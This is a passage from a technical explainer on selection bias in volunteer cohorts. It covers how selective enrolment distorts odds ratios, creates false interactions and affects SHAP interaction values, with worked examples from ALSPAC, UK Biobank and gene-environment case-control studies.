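Real enrolment may not follow the log-additive model, so Gkatzionis and colleagues also ran a numerical study with a binary feature. They combined the three kinds of outcome with three other enrolment models and simulated 10 million people for each setting. One enrolment model was logistic, another was probit (a similar curve based on the normal distribution), and the last enrolled people at both extremes of a hidden score.

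The interaction estimated by fitting the log-additive model to the enrolment data predicted the bias well, whether 10% or 90% of people took part, though the bias was not proportional to the interaction in the true enrolment model. For yes-or-no outcomes, the estimate had to predict the bias well, because a log-additive model with an interaction can match any four enrolment rates exactly. The results for continuous and count outcomes are therefore more informative. The pattern did not hold for a normally distributed feature, so it may not hold for features such as age or BMI.

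A logistic enrolment model without an interaction still produced a small bias. Suppose a feature and a disease each halve the odds of taking part. If 80% of people with neither take part, the odds ratio among participants is 10% too low. If only 5% of them take part, it is about 1% too low, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are small. This affects how researchers should build weighting models, which a later section covers.

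### An application to mothers and children

Gkatzionis and colleagues then looked for associations between six traits of mothers and the sex of their children in ALSPAC, a study that recruited pregnant women in the Avon area of England in the early 1990s. A mother's education or smoking should have little to do with whether she has a son or a daughter, so a new association among participants in a later follow-up suggests selection bias. When the children were 20, 35.9% of daughters but only 22.0% of sons returned a questionnaire.

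The coefficients below are for having a son:

| Mother's trait | Everyone | Families who returned the questionnaire | Bias | Estimated $\delta_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.018 | 0.116 | 0.134 | 0.133 |
| Smoking before pregnancy | 0.054 | −0.149 | −0.203 | −0.238 |
| Age | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| BMI | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Depression | −0.051 | −0.085 | −0.034 | −0.050 |
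| Length of pregnancy | −0.033 | −0.066 | −0.033 | −0.012 |

Among the families who responded, more educated mothers appeared more likely to have had sons (p = 0.000016). The sons of less educated mothers had been especially likely to drop out. All six traits were associated with returning the questionnaire, but only education and smoking showed clear evidence of interacting with the child's sex. A researcher who checked only which traits predicted participation would have expected bias in all six associations.

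The 95% confidence interval for $\delta_3$ contained the observed bias for every trait, both for this questionnaire and for a clinic visit at about 17. Since the formula follows from algebra, this agreement is mainly a check that the log-additive model was a good enough approximation. The coefficients are in different units, so the small biases for age and length of pregnancy don't mean that selection left those associations unchanged. The coefficient for length of pregnancy doubled, but the reason is unclear because both it and its interaction are so uncertain.

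### The direction of the bias

If a feature and a disease both make people less likely to enrol, a common expectation is that the association between them will look weaker, or more negative, among participants. Whether this happens depends on how the two effects combine. The invented enrolment rates below all apply to a population with an odds ratio of 3:

| How the effects combine | Neither | Older only | Disease only | Both | Odds ratio in the cohort |
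|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They multiply | 8% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 3 |
| They add | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| Having both deters people less than multiplication implies | 8% | 6% | 4% | 3.5% | 3.5 |
| They add, but older people enrol more | 8% | 10% | 4% | 6% | 3.6 |

The cohort's odds ratio is 3 times the product of the "neither" and "both" rates, divided by the product of the two middle rates. Jiang and Ding (2016) use this relationship in *The Directions of Selection Bias* to derive rules that don't require the exact rates. If the feature and the disease both raise or both lower enrolment, and their interaction is zero or negative on the probability, ratio or odds scale, the cohort's odds ratio is no higher than the true one. If one raises enrolment and the other lowers it, and the interaction is zero or positive, the cohort's odds ratio is no lower than the true one.

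They apply the rule to a case-control study in which mothers who had taken antibiotics during pregnancy had 1.42 times the odds of losing a baby to sudden infant death syndrome. If antibiotic use and the baby's death both made families more likely to be in the study, with no positive interaction, selection can't explain the association, and the true odds ratio is at least 1.42. The conclusion depends on outside knowledge about how families entered the study and doesn't account for confounding or chance.

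*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2018) gives exact formulas for the bias and shows that the interaction on the ratio scale determines its sign. It illustrates this with some of Berkson's hospital figures. The admission rates were 0.41% for people with neither diabetes nor gallbladder inflammation, 0.56% for those with diabetes only, 0.45% for those with gallbladder inflammation only and 0.93% for those with both. The diseases were unrelated in the population but had an odds ratio of 1.50 among hospital patients. The invented admission rates in the earlier example made diabetes look protective, so selecting hospital patients can produce an association in either direction.

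### Enrolment that depends on an unmeasured cause of the outcome

Many cohort studies are used to predict diseases that people develop years after joining. A future diagnosis can't affect enrolment, but a cause of the disease can. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) also covers this case, because it counts participation as a collider if the exposure (or one of its causes) and the outcome (or one of its causes) both affect participation.

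Suppose 20% of people have a family history of a disease, whether or not they smoke, and the cohort doesn't record family history:

| | Risk for non-smokers | Risk for smokers |
|---|---|---|
| No family history (80%) | 4% | 8% |
| Family history (20%) | 16% | 32% |
| Everyone | 6.4% | 12.8% |

Suppose 5% of people enrol, but non-smokers with a family history enrol at 10% because they are worried about the disease. A third of the non-smokers in the cohort then have a family history, and the risk among non-smoking participants is 8%. The risk among smokers is still 12.8%, so smoking appears to multiply the risk by 1.6 instead of 2.

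The participation ratio is 1.27 for non-smokers and 1 for smokers, even though nobody had the disease at enrolment. Non-smokers who later fell ill were more likely to have a family history, and so were more likely to join. If the cohort recorded family history and the model included it, enrolment would depend only on the model's features, and the ratio would be 1 for every combination of smoking and family history.

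Selection also changed an association in the hospital simulation described earlier, but there the disease itself affected who was in the sample.

### Selection bias without a collider

Now suppose family history doubles enrolment among smokers as well. Smoking no longer affects enrolment, so participation is not a collider between smoking and family history, and the two remain unrelated among participants. A third of participants in each group have a family history, and the risk is 8% for non-smokers and 16% for smokers. The risk ratio is 2, as in the population, but the risk difference is 8 percentage points, compared with 6.4 in the population.

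Miguel Hernán describes this kind of bias in *Invited Commentary* (2017). It can arise when people are selected on a cause of the outcome that is unrelated to the exposure, if the exposure affects the outcome and the other cause's association with the outcome varies with the level of exposure. In his example, family history adds 12 percentage points of risk for non-smokers and 24 for smokers, so selecting on family history changes the risk difference for smoking. The risk ratio stays the same because family history multiplies the risk by 4 in both groups.

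If there is no confounding, the 8-point difference is the correct effect of smoking among the participants. It is wrong only as an estimate for the population, in which family history is less common. When family history affected participation only among non-smokers, the comparison was wrong for the participants too, because smokers and non-smokers in the cohort differed in family history.

A causal diagram doesn't normally show whether one variable changes the effect of another. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* notes this and adds an informal dotted arrow to represent such a change. A researcher who looks only for colliders could therefore miss the bias.

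Selecting people on an unmeasured characteristic can also change a model's log-odds attributions, even if the odds ratio is the same in every subgroup. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (Kenah, 2020) gives an example in which a treatment has an odds ratio of 2 both among people with a certain characteristic and among people without it. The odds ratio for everyone together ranges from 1.57 to 2.00, depending on how common the characteristic is.

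Hernán credits Sander Greenland with demonstrating selection bias without a collider in 1977, using a cohort that had lost some of its members. The risk ratio was 2.05 among those who remained and 1.69 in the full cohort, although loss had appeared unrelated to exposure. Kenah rechecked the figures and found that chance could explain the difference. When he multiplied the cohort's size by 100 to reduce the role of chance, exposure and loss were no longer independent, which would make loss a collider. Greenland's data are therefore weak evidence that selection bias can occur without a collider, but the family history example shows by arithmetic alone that it can.

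## How selective participation creates interactions

In an earlier example, a disease deterred older people from enrolling, which weakened its association with age in the cohort. If the disease mainly deters older people who live alone, a model fitted to the cohort will understate the association among people who live alone but not among others. The model will then contain an interaction between age and living alone that doesn't exist in the population.

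### Three meanings of "interaction"

Epidemiologists often use "interaction" and "effect modification" as synonyms. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, gives them separate definitions. Take two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that are each 0 or 1. All the definitions compare the difference that $X_1$ makes to the average outcome when $X_2=1$ with the difference it makes when $X_2=0$. They vary in whether we observe each feature or set it:

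| Term | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical interaction | Observed | Observed | Is $X_1$ associated with the outcome differently in the two groups? |
| Effect modification | Set | Observed | Does $X_1$ have a different effect in the two groups? |
| Causal interaction | Set | Set | Would changing $X_2$ change the effect of $X_1$? |

In symbols, there is a causal interaction on the probability scale if

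$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(1,1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(0,1)]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(1,0)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(0,0)],$$

where $do(a,b)$ sets $X_1$ to $a$ and $X_2$ to $b$. This is the same as saying that the effect of changing both features differs from the sum of their separate effects.

VanderWeele illustrates the difference with a randomised trial of a drug for high blood pressure, in which a gene affects both people's hair colour and how well the drug works. Suppose the drug prevents high blood pressure in 20% of people with one variant of the gene and in nobody else. If 80% of red-haired people have the variant, compared with 30% of others, the drug helps 16% of red-haired people and 6% of others. Hair colour therefore modifies the drug's effect, but there is no causal interaction between the two, because dyeing someone's hair would not change how well the drug works. Nilsson, Bonander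 and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *A directed acyclic graph for interactions* and call this "effect modification by proxy".

A causal interaction can also exist without effect modification. In another of VanderWeele's examples, exercise changes how well a diet drug works, but active children also eat more sugar. The two influences can cancel, so that the drug works equally well for active and inactive children. VanderWeele thinks exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation could leave only slight effect modification even when the causal interaction is large.

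Showing a causal interaction usually requires stronger assumptions than showing that an effect differs between groups. Randomising the drug is enough to show whether its effect differs between active and inactive children, but not whether making inactive children exercise would change the drug's effect. According to Nilsson and colleagues, a causal interaction can be identified if neither feature is confounded. Researchers can rarely be confident of that for even one feature in a cohort.

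The causal question in the opening case is whether living alone affects older people differently from younger people. This is a question about effect modification, because nobody can set a person's age. The fitted model contains only a statistical interaction between age and living alone among participants.

### How interactions depend on the scale

The next table describes a constructed population, which the rest of the section uses to show what selection does:

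| Group | Odds of disease | Risk of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, lives with others | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| Older, lives with others | 0.3 | 23.1% |
| Younger, lives alone | 0.2 | 16.7% |
| Older, lives alone | 0.6 | 37.5% |

Being older triples the odds whether or not people live alone, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, being older adds 14.0 percentage points for people who live with others and 20.8 for people who live alone, an interaction of 6.8 points.

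Both scales are valid. Nilsson and colleagues note that two variables that influence an outcome will always interact on some scale, because a nonlinear change of scale can make equal differences unequal. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore defines the absence of a causal interaction separately for differences in risk, log-risk and log-odds.

The National Academies' *Genes, Behavior, and the Social Environment* (2006) warns that researchers using different scales could make different public health recommendations about the same biology. Suppose living alone causes the extra disease in the table, and a charity can find companions for 100 people. This would prevent about 14 cases if all 100 were older but only about 8 if they were all younger, although the odds ratio for living alone is 2 at both ages. VanderWeele favours the probability scale for this kind of reason,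 but adds that even a causal interaction on that scale doesn't necessarily mean that two causes work together biologically.

Selective participation can create the pattern in the opening case, or one in which risk rises with age in one group and falls in another. Neither pattern depends on the choice between these scales.

### SHAP interaction values

An ordinary SHAP value includes a feature's share of any interactions. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, proposed SHAP interaction values to separate them out. For features $i$ and $j$,

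$$\Phi_{i,j}=\sum_{A\subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-2)!}{2\,(n-1)!}\,\nabla_{ij}(A),$$

$$\nabla_{ij}(A)=v(A\cup\{i,j\})-v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A\cup\{j\})+v(A).$$

Here $v(A)$ is the same average prediction as in the ordinary Shapley formula, and $\nabla_{ij}(A)$ is how much more feature $i$ changes it when $j$ is already known than when it isn't. The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between two entries, $\Phi_{i,j}$ and $\Phi_{j,i}$. The main effect of a feature is what remains of its ordinary SHAP value:

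$$\Phi_{i,i}=\phi_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\Phi_{i,j}.$$

In the earlier example of a smoker with high blood pressure, the average prediction was 12% with nothing known, 16% with smoking known, 18% with blood pressure known and 24% with both known. With only two features, $A$ can only be empty, so the total interaction is 24 − 16 − 18 + 12 = 2 points, or 1 point in each entry. Smoking's ordinary SHAP value of 5 points becomes a main effect of 4, and blood pressure's 7 becomes 6. The two main effects and the interaction add up to the same 12 points as before.

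These 2 points are much less than the interaction in the model's predictions, which is 24 − 8 − 12 + 4 = 8 points. The SHAP total is smaller because it compares the person with a background in which half the people smoke and half have high blood pressure. For two independent yes-or-no features with background shares $a$ and $b$, the SHAP total for a person with both is $(1-a)(1-b)$ times the interaction in the model. Each single entry is half of that total.

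The choice between marginal and conditional averages also affects the interaction value. In the earlier waist and BMI example, the model was linear and ignored BMI. The marginal averages give an interaction of 16 − 16 − 10 + 10 = 0, which is correct for the model. The conditional averages give 16 − 16 − 14.8 + 10 = −4.8 points, because waist and BMI carry much of the same information. Lundberg and colleagues define the method with conditional averages, so a non-zero SHAP interaction value may reflect correlated features rather than an interaction in the model.

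Selection can produce a nonzero interaction even when it leaves the model unchanged. Suppose the four groups in the constructed population are the same size, and older people living alone enrol half as often as everyone else, whether or not they have the disease. The model's log-odds stay additive, but age and living alone are negatively correlated among participants. The conditional interaction for an older person living alone is 0.17, while the marginal interaction is zero.

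Researchers should also report the scale of SHAP interaction values, because software can calculate them in log-odds or in probabilities. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) says there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for such a change of scale. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a prediction whose log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 88%, but the average probability is 74%.

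*Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) lists other interaction scores that divide the prediction differently between single features and groups of features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) calculates interactions from a causal model of the outcome, and illustrates them with causal models learned from benchmark datasets. With a causal model learned from a selected cohort, these scores could contain the same false interactions as ordinary ones.

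### The interaction odds ratio among participants

Write $O(a,b)$ for the odds of disease in the population, where $a=1$ means older and $b=1$ means living alone. The interaction odds ratio is the odds ratio for age among people living alone, divided by the odds ratio for age among people living with others:

$$\theta=\frac{O(1,1)/O(0,1)}{O(1,0)/O(0,0)}=\frac{O(1,1)\,O(0,0)}{O(1,0)\,O(0,1)}.$$

Its logarithm is the interaction on the log-odds scale. Since the odds among participants are the population odds multiplied by the participation ratio $r(a,b)$, replacing each $O$ with $O\times r$ gives

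$$\theta_{\text{participants}}=\theta\times\frac{r(1,1)\,r(0,0)}{r(1,0)\,r(0,1)}.$$

The last fraction is the artefact. It equals 1 when

$$\ln r(1,1)-\ln r(1,0)=\ln r(0,1)-\ln r(0,0),$$

which means that $\ln r$ is additive in the two features. Selection therefore changes the log-odds interaction exactly when $\ln r$ is not additive.

Gkatzionis and colleagues showed that an interaction between a feature and the outcome in a log-additive enrolment model biases that feature's coefficient. Here, the logarithm of the artefact is the three-way interaction between both features and the outcome in the same kind of model. Enrolment can therefore depend on age, living alone and disease, and on every two-way interaction among them, without creating a false log-odds interaction between age and living alone.

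Suppose everyone in the constructed population enrols at 10% except older people who live alone and have a diagnosis, who enrol at 2.5%.

| Group | Odds in the population | Enrolment with a diagnosis | Enrolment without one | $r$ | Odds in the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, lives with others | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Older, lives with others | 0.3 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Younger, lives alone | 0.2 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.2 |
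| Older, lives alone | 0.6 | 2.5% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Among participants living with others, being older still triples the odds. Among those living alone, being older lowers the odds from 0.2 to 0.15, so age looks protective. The interaction odds ratio is therefore 0.25 in the cohort instead of the population value of 1, and the log-odds interaction is ln 0.25 = −1.39 instead of 0. On the probability scale, the interaction is −17.6 percentage points in the cohort, compared with +6.8 in the population.

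With a uniform background over the four groups, the SHAP values in log-odds for an older person living alone are:

| | Model of the population | Model of the cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of being older | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Main effect of living alone | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Interaction, total | 0 | −0.35 |
| Ordinary SHAP value for being older | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary SHAP value for living alone | 0.35 | −0.17 |

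The interaction total of −0.35 is a quarter of −1.39, and the software would report it as two entries of −0.17. If 18.5% of people in the background lived alone, as in UK Biobank, and half were older whether or not they lived alone, the total would be −0.56.

Selection in one group also changes the explanations for people in other groups. The older people who live with others enrolled normally, and their predicted risk is correct. But their ordinary SHAP value for being older falls from 0.55 to 0.38 because the calculation averages over a background that includes people living alone.

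A larger sample wouldn't expose the problem. If each of the four groups has 100,000 people, the cohort has about 37,000 participants, and the log-odds interaction has a standard error of about 0.06. The false interaction is then about 23 standard errors from zero. It would also appear in any other cohort that the same people avoided.

### Which patterns of enrolment create an artefact

The artefact depends on how barriers to enrolment combine. The next table varies enrolment among people with a diagnosis and keeps it at 10% for everyone else. Each list has the groups in the same order as before: neither feature, older only, living alone only, both.

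| Enrolment with a diagnosis | Odds in the cohort | Interaction odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 2.5% | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10%, 5%, 5%, 2.5% | 0.1, 0.15, 0.1, 0.15 | 1 |
| 10%, 6%, 6%, 2% | 0.1, 0.18, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 10%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.1, 0.15, 0.1, 0.3 | 2 |

In the second row, being older and living alone each halve enrolment among people with a diagnosis, so together they reduce it to a quarter. Those who are older and live alone enrol at 2.5%, as in the first row, but there is no spurious interaction on the log-odds scale. The main effects are still wrong (the odds ratio for age is 1.5 instead of 3), and so is the interaction on the probability scale, which is zero instead of 6.8 points.

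The third row matches the opening case, with a flat risk among participants who live alone. Being older and living alone each lower enrolment by 4 percentage points. These additive effects are enough to create a false interaction in log-odds, even with no extra obstacle for people who have both features.

In the last row, either feature alone deters people with a diagnosis from participating, and having both makes no further difference. This could happen if a single problem, such as not being able to drive, is enough to make people decline. The false interaction is positive in this case.

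Selective participation can also hide a real interaction. If the interaction odds ratio in the population were 4, the enrolment pattern in the first row would reduce it to 1 among participants, and a researcher would find the same odds ratio for age in both groups.

Jiang and Ding's rules about the direction of selection bias are less useful for interactions. Applying them separately to people living alone and people living with others might show that both odds ratios for age are too low. But the interaction odds ratio is one of these divided by the other, so it could still be too low, too high or correct.

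As with single associations, a constant $r$ leaves the interaction unchanged only on the log-odds scale. If a diagnosis halves enrolment in all four groups, the interaction on the probability scale falls from 6.8 to 5.7 percentage points.

### When the diagnosis is a feature

Many cohort models use a diagnosis at enrolment to predict a later event, such as a hospital admission. That event can't have affected enrolment, but a related problem can still occur if people with the same diagnosis differ in how ill they are.

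In a second constructed example, the risk of admission is 10% for people without a diagnosis, 20% for people with mild disease and 40% for people with severe disease. Half the people with a diagnosis have severe disease. Living near the assessment centre has no effect on the risk, and the cohort doesn't record severity. The enrolment rate is 2% for people with severe disease who live far from the centre and 10% for everyone else.

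Among participants with a diagnosis who live nearby, half have severe disease, so their risk is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30%. Among those who live far away, five have mild disease for every one with severe disease, so their risk is (5 × 20 + 40) / 6 = 23.3%.

| | Lives near the centre | Lives far away |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 10% | 10% |
| Diagnosis, in the population | 30% | 30% |
| Diagnosis, among participants | 30% | 23.3% |

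A model of these participants would contain an interaction between diagnosis and distance. Distance is a proxy for severity among the participants, much as hair colour was a proxy for a gene in the drug trial, but here selective enrolment created the link. Moving a participant further away would not change their risk. A reader who missed this might conclude that hospitals near the centre admit patients too readily, or that living in the country protects people with the disease.

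As in the earlier family history example, the participation ratio differs from 1 even though nobody had the outcome at enrolment. It is 0.71 for people with a diagnosis who live far away. Adding an accurate measure of severity to the model would remove the artefact, but a crude measure would remove only part of it.

A model can have a false interaction between diagnosis and distance even if everyone takes part. Suppose a tenth of people have the disease, and half of those with mild disease who live far away never get a diagnosis. Diagnosed people who live far away are then more likely to be severely ill than those nearby, and their risk is 33.3% rather than 30%. Among people without a diagnosis, the risk is nearly the same, at 10.3% far away and 10% nearby. The diagnosis itself is a collider, because distance and severity both affect who gets one.

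Akimova, Breen and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in genetics in *Gene-environment dependencies lead to collider bias in models with polygenic scores*. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Researchers often put one in a regression with a feature such as smoking or years of schooling, which may depend partly on genes. If an unmeasured factor affects both that feature and the outcome, including the feature biases the score's coefficient, whether researchers are studying mediation, confounding or interactions. In their simulations, the bias grew with the correlation between the score and the feature and with the strength of the unmeasured factor.

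False interactions in odds ratios can also arise without selection or a collider. *False Appearance of Gene–Environment Interactions in Genetic Association Studies* (Su and Lee, 2016) discusses cases in which genes and exposures are independent. Suppose a gene multiplies the odds of a disease by 4, while an exposure and an unmeasured factor each multiply them by 20. If half of all people have the unmeasured factor, the baseline odds are 0.01, and the gene, exposure and factor are independent, the gene's odds ratio is 3.3 among unexposed people and 2.4 among exposed people. The two differ because averaging over an unmeasured factor shrinks an odds ratio by an amount that depends on the baseline risk. An unexpected log-odds interaction in a cohort is therefore not, on its own, evidence of selective participation.

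### Gene-environment interactions in case-control studies

Epidemiologists worked out much of this theory for studies of genes and environments. *Joint Effect of Genes and Environment Distorted by Selection Biases* (Wacholder, Chatterjee and Hartge, 2002) discusses plans for a study of whether DNA repair genes change the effect of smoking on lung cancer. The researchers needed a comparison group without lung cancer and considered hospital patients, who might be more willing than the general public to give blood. But many hospital patients have cardiovascular disease, which smoking also causes.

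They showed that the estimated interaction odds ratio equals the true one divided by the interaction odds ratio for the disease that put the comparison group in hospital. This is the same formula as for the artefact, except that the distortion comes from people without the outcome, who appear in the denominator of $r$. If smoking and the gene don't interact on the log-odds scale for cardiovascular disease, the estimated interaction for lung cancer is correct, even if both raise the risk of cardiovascular disease.

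One of their hypothetical examples has these numbers:

| | Neither | Smokes | Has the gene variant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 100 | 300 | 300 | 900 |
| Representative comparison group | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cardiovascular patients | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Odds ratio, representative comparison | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Odds ratio, cardiovascular comparison | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

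With the cardiovascular patients, both separate odds ratios are half what they should be. The interaction odds ratio is still correct, because 9 / (3 × 3) and 2.25 / (1.5 × 1.5) both equal 1. But the additive interaction drops from 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4 with the representative group to 2.25 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.25 with the cardiovascular patients.

In another of their examples, smoking and the gene have additive effects on cardiovascular disease, and the comparison group contains 100, 300, 300 and 500 people. With 100, 400, 400 and 700 lung cancer patients, the true interaction odds ratio is 0.44 but the estimate is 0.79. The additive interaction should be zero and comes out at −0.27. (The paper's caption links the −0.27 to the proper comparison group, but it matches the cardiovascular patients.)

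Wacholder and colleagues say that the same algebra applies to any biased selection of cases or controls, including a population study in which some groups decline to take part. Their argument therefore supports using $r$ for volunteer cohorts, but their numbers are illustrative and don't show how large the bias usually is.

They also found that mixing comparison groups can create a false interaction. Suppose the odds ratios for smoking only, the gene only and both are 2, 4 and 8 for one control disease and 4, 2 and 8 for another. Neither disease has an interaction on the log-odds scale, because 2 × 4 = 8. An equal mixture of the two has odds ratios of 3, 3 and 8. Since 8 is less than 3 × 3, using this mixture as the control group makes the estimated interaction for lung cancer 12.5% too high. They expect this bias to be minor unless the effects are large.

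Cohorts with several recruitment routes could have the same problem. Suppose a cohort recruits by letter and through a website, and each route brings in 5% of people without a diagnosis. A diagnosis halves enrolment among older people who would come through the letter and among people living alone who would come through the website. Neither route alone creates an interaction artefact. In the combined cohort, the ratio of participation with a diagnosis to participation without one is 1 for people who are neither older nor living alone, 0.75 for those who are only one of these, and 0.5 for those who are both. This multiplies the interaction odds ratio by 0.89.

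Combining samples can also create an interaction between a feature and the sample people came from. In UK Biobank, for example, the association between type 2 diabetes risk variants and BMI differs between samples with unusually many people with diabetes and samples with unusually few (Barry, Gholipourshahraki and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)*). If a researcher pooled two such samples, a flexible model could learn a different association in each, even if the variants affect everyone in the same way.

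### A condition that rules out the artefact

In 2003, Morimoto and colleagues gave a simple condition for avoiding selection bias in gene-environment interactions. *Design and analysis issues in gene and environment studies* restates the condition as a requirement that participation not differ by genotype among people with the same exposure and disease status. The participation ratio then depends only on the exposure, so $r(1,1)=r(0,1)$ and $r(1,0)=r(0,0)$, and all the terms in the artefact cancel.

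This is plausible for many genes, because few people know their genotype and most variants have little effect on whether someone answers a letter. The review lists alleles that influence behaviour as a possible exception. For example, a variant of an aldehyde dehydrogenase gene makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, and people's drinking may affect whether they take part. The condition is much less plausible for age and living alone, since both could easily affect enrolment among people with the same diagnosis. The condition is also stricter than necessary, as the enrolment pattern of 10%, 5%, 5% and 2.5% shows.

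Ancestry can link genotype to participation even if the gene does not affect participation. Cheng and Lee (2012), in *Assessing the joint effect of population stratification and sample selection*, studied populations containing hidden subgroups with different gene frequencies, exposure rates and disease risks. The artefact in their formula is again a product of two terms divided by a product of two others.

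They calculated how often a standard test would find an interaction where none existed, with 500 cases, 500 controls and two subgroups. In one setting, the odds of having the gene and the odds of exposure were both five times as high in one subgroup as in the other, and the disease was equally common in both. The test kept to its intended error rate of 5% when sampling was representative. The rate rose to 17% when controls from one subgroup were under-represented by a factor of five relative to the other, and to 55% when the gene and the exposure were also correlated within one of the subgroups.

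When exposure was equally common in both subgroups and unrelated to the gene within them, uneven sampling produced a false association for the gene but no false interaction. A study's interaction estimate can therefore be correct even when its main effects are badly biased.

### Simulations of genotype and ancestry in UK Biobank

Yu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Genotype-Population Interaction Effects by Ancestry Principal Components*, looked for genetic effects that vary with ancestry among European participants in UK Biobank. They measured ancestry with principal components, continuous scores that summarise genetic similarity. Their main comparison was between 7,487 white British participants and 6,913 from other white backgrounds. They found interactions for educational qualifications and age at first sex.

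Yu and colleagues ran simulations to see whether selective participation alone could produce such results. They simulated a trait without any interaction and let it affect participation by different amounts in the two groups. They then tested for an interaction in two ways. A reaction norm model lets genetic effects change gradually with the ancestry score. A bivariate model treats the groups separately and tests whether genetic effects in one are perfectly correlated with those in the other. The odds ratios below describe how strongly the trait affected participation, and 1 means no effect:

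| Odds ratio, white British | Odds ratio, other white | False positives, reaction norm model | False positives, bivariate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 55% | 2% |
| 2 | 3 | 64% | 6% |

Strong selection caused no problems when it was equal in both groups, but when it was unequal, the reaction norm model produced a false interaction more than half the time.

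Morimoto and colleagues' condition protects odds ratios for a yes-or-no outcome. It does not cover the simulated trait, which was continuous, even though selection acted on the trait and the group and not directly on genotype. Suppose everyone enrols in one group, but in the other only people above the average for a normally distributed trait do. A small genetic effect in the second group then shrinks to about 36% of its true size. Comparing the groups shows an interaction, even though genotype did not directly influence who enrolled.

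The bivariate model is less sensitive to this because shrinking all the genetic effects in a group by the same factor doesn't change their correlation with the other group's effects. However, when two traits both affected participation, the model gave few false interactions but biased genetic correlations of −0.25 to −0.34 between the traits.

For the real data on qualifications, the bivariate model also detected a difference between the groups, with a genetic correlation of 0.26 (p = 0.0008). This is reasonable evidence that unequal selection of the kind simulated doesn't explain the result. The result doesn't show that the same genes affect education differently depending on ancestry, because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, many of the other white participants may descend from recent immigrants, whose social circumstances could also differ. For age at first sex, the bivariate model detected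 no difference (p = 0.52). Yu and colleagues suggest that it lacked statistical power, but given the simulations, unequal selection is also a possible explanation.

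## How large participation effects are in real cohorts

The size of these distortions depends on how strongly illness and other characteristics affect enrolment, and most cohorts have little data on the people who did not enrol. According to Fry and colleagues, UK Biobank kept only the sex, month and year of birth, area deprivation score and location of non-participants, so its records do not show which of them were ill. The records do show that 6.4% of invited women joined, compared with 5.1% of men, and that 9.6% of invited people took part in South West England but only 4.3% in the west of Scotland.

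### Who joins UK Biobank

To learn about anything else, researchers have to compare the participants with people in surveys of the general population. Munafò and colleagues report that 11% of participants smoked, compared with 19% of the UK population, and that 17% had no qualifications, compared with 25%. Age doesn't explain the difference in smoking. Fry and colleagues found that 15% of male participants aged 45 to 54 smoked, compared with 22% of men that age in the Health Survey for England, which surveys a random sample of households each year.

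The gaps in disease are harder to interpret because they come from self-reports. In the same age group, 4.6% of male participants reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.9% of men in the survey. Much of this gap comes from irregular heart rhythms (1.5% and 5.7%), which the two studies may have asked about differently. For heart attacks, the figures were 1.7% and 2.1%. Death rates don't depend on self-reports. At ages 70 to 74, participants' death rates were lower than national rates by 46% for men and 56% for women.

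The earlier figures for poor health, 4.4% of participants and 9.3% of the census sample, imply that people in poor health joined at about 0.45 times the rate of everyone else.

### Illness and later participation

After people have joined a cohort, its researchers can see who declines the next request. Tyrrell, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic predictors of participation in optional components of UK Biobank*, studied four such requests. The odds ratios below compare people who had each condition with people who didn't, after adjustment for age and sex:

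| Request | Type 2 diabetes | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Online food questionnaires | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Wearing an activity monitor | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| Mental health questionnaire | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Short form about the participant's details | 0.94 | 0.88 |

People with diabetes were less likely to agree to all four, while people with depression were about as likely as others to agree to most of them. These figures concern the conditions themselves, but they don't show that diabetes made people decline, since poverty or lack of schooling could contribute to both diabetes and refusal.

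Tyrrell and colleagues also used Mendelian randomisation, which is less vulnerable to that kind of confounding. Doubling the genetic liability to schizophrenia lowered the odds of completing the mental health questionnaire by 3%, and doubling the liability to Alzheimer's disease lowered them by 2.4%. About five more years of education raised the odds by 78%. Most people with a raised genetic risk of schizophrenia never develop it, so liability is only a correlate of diagnosis.

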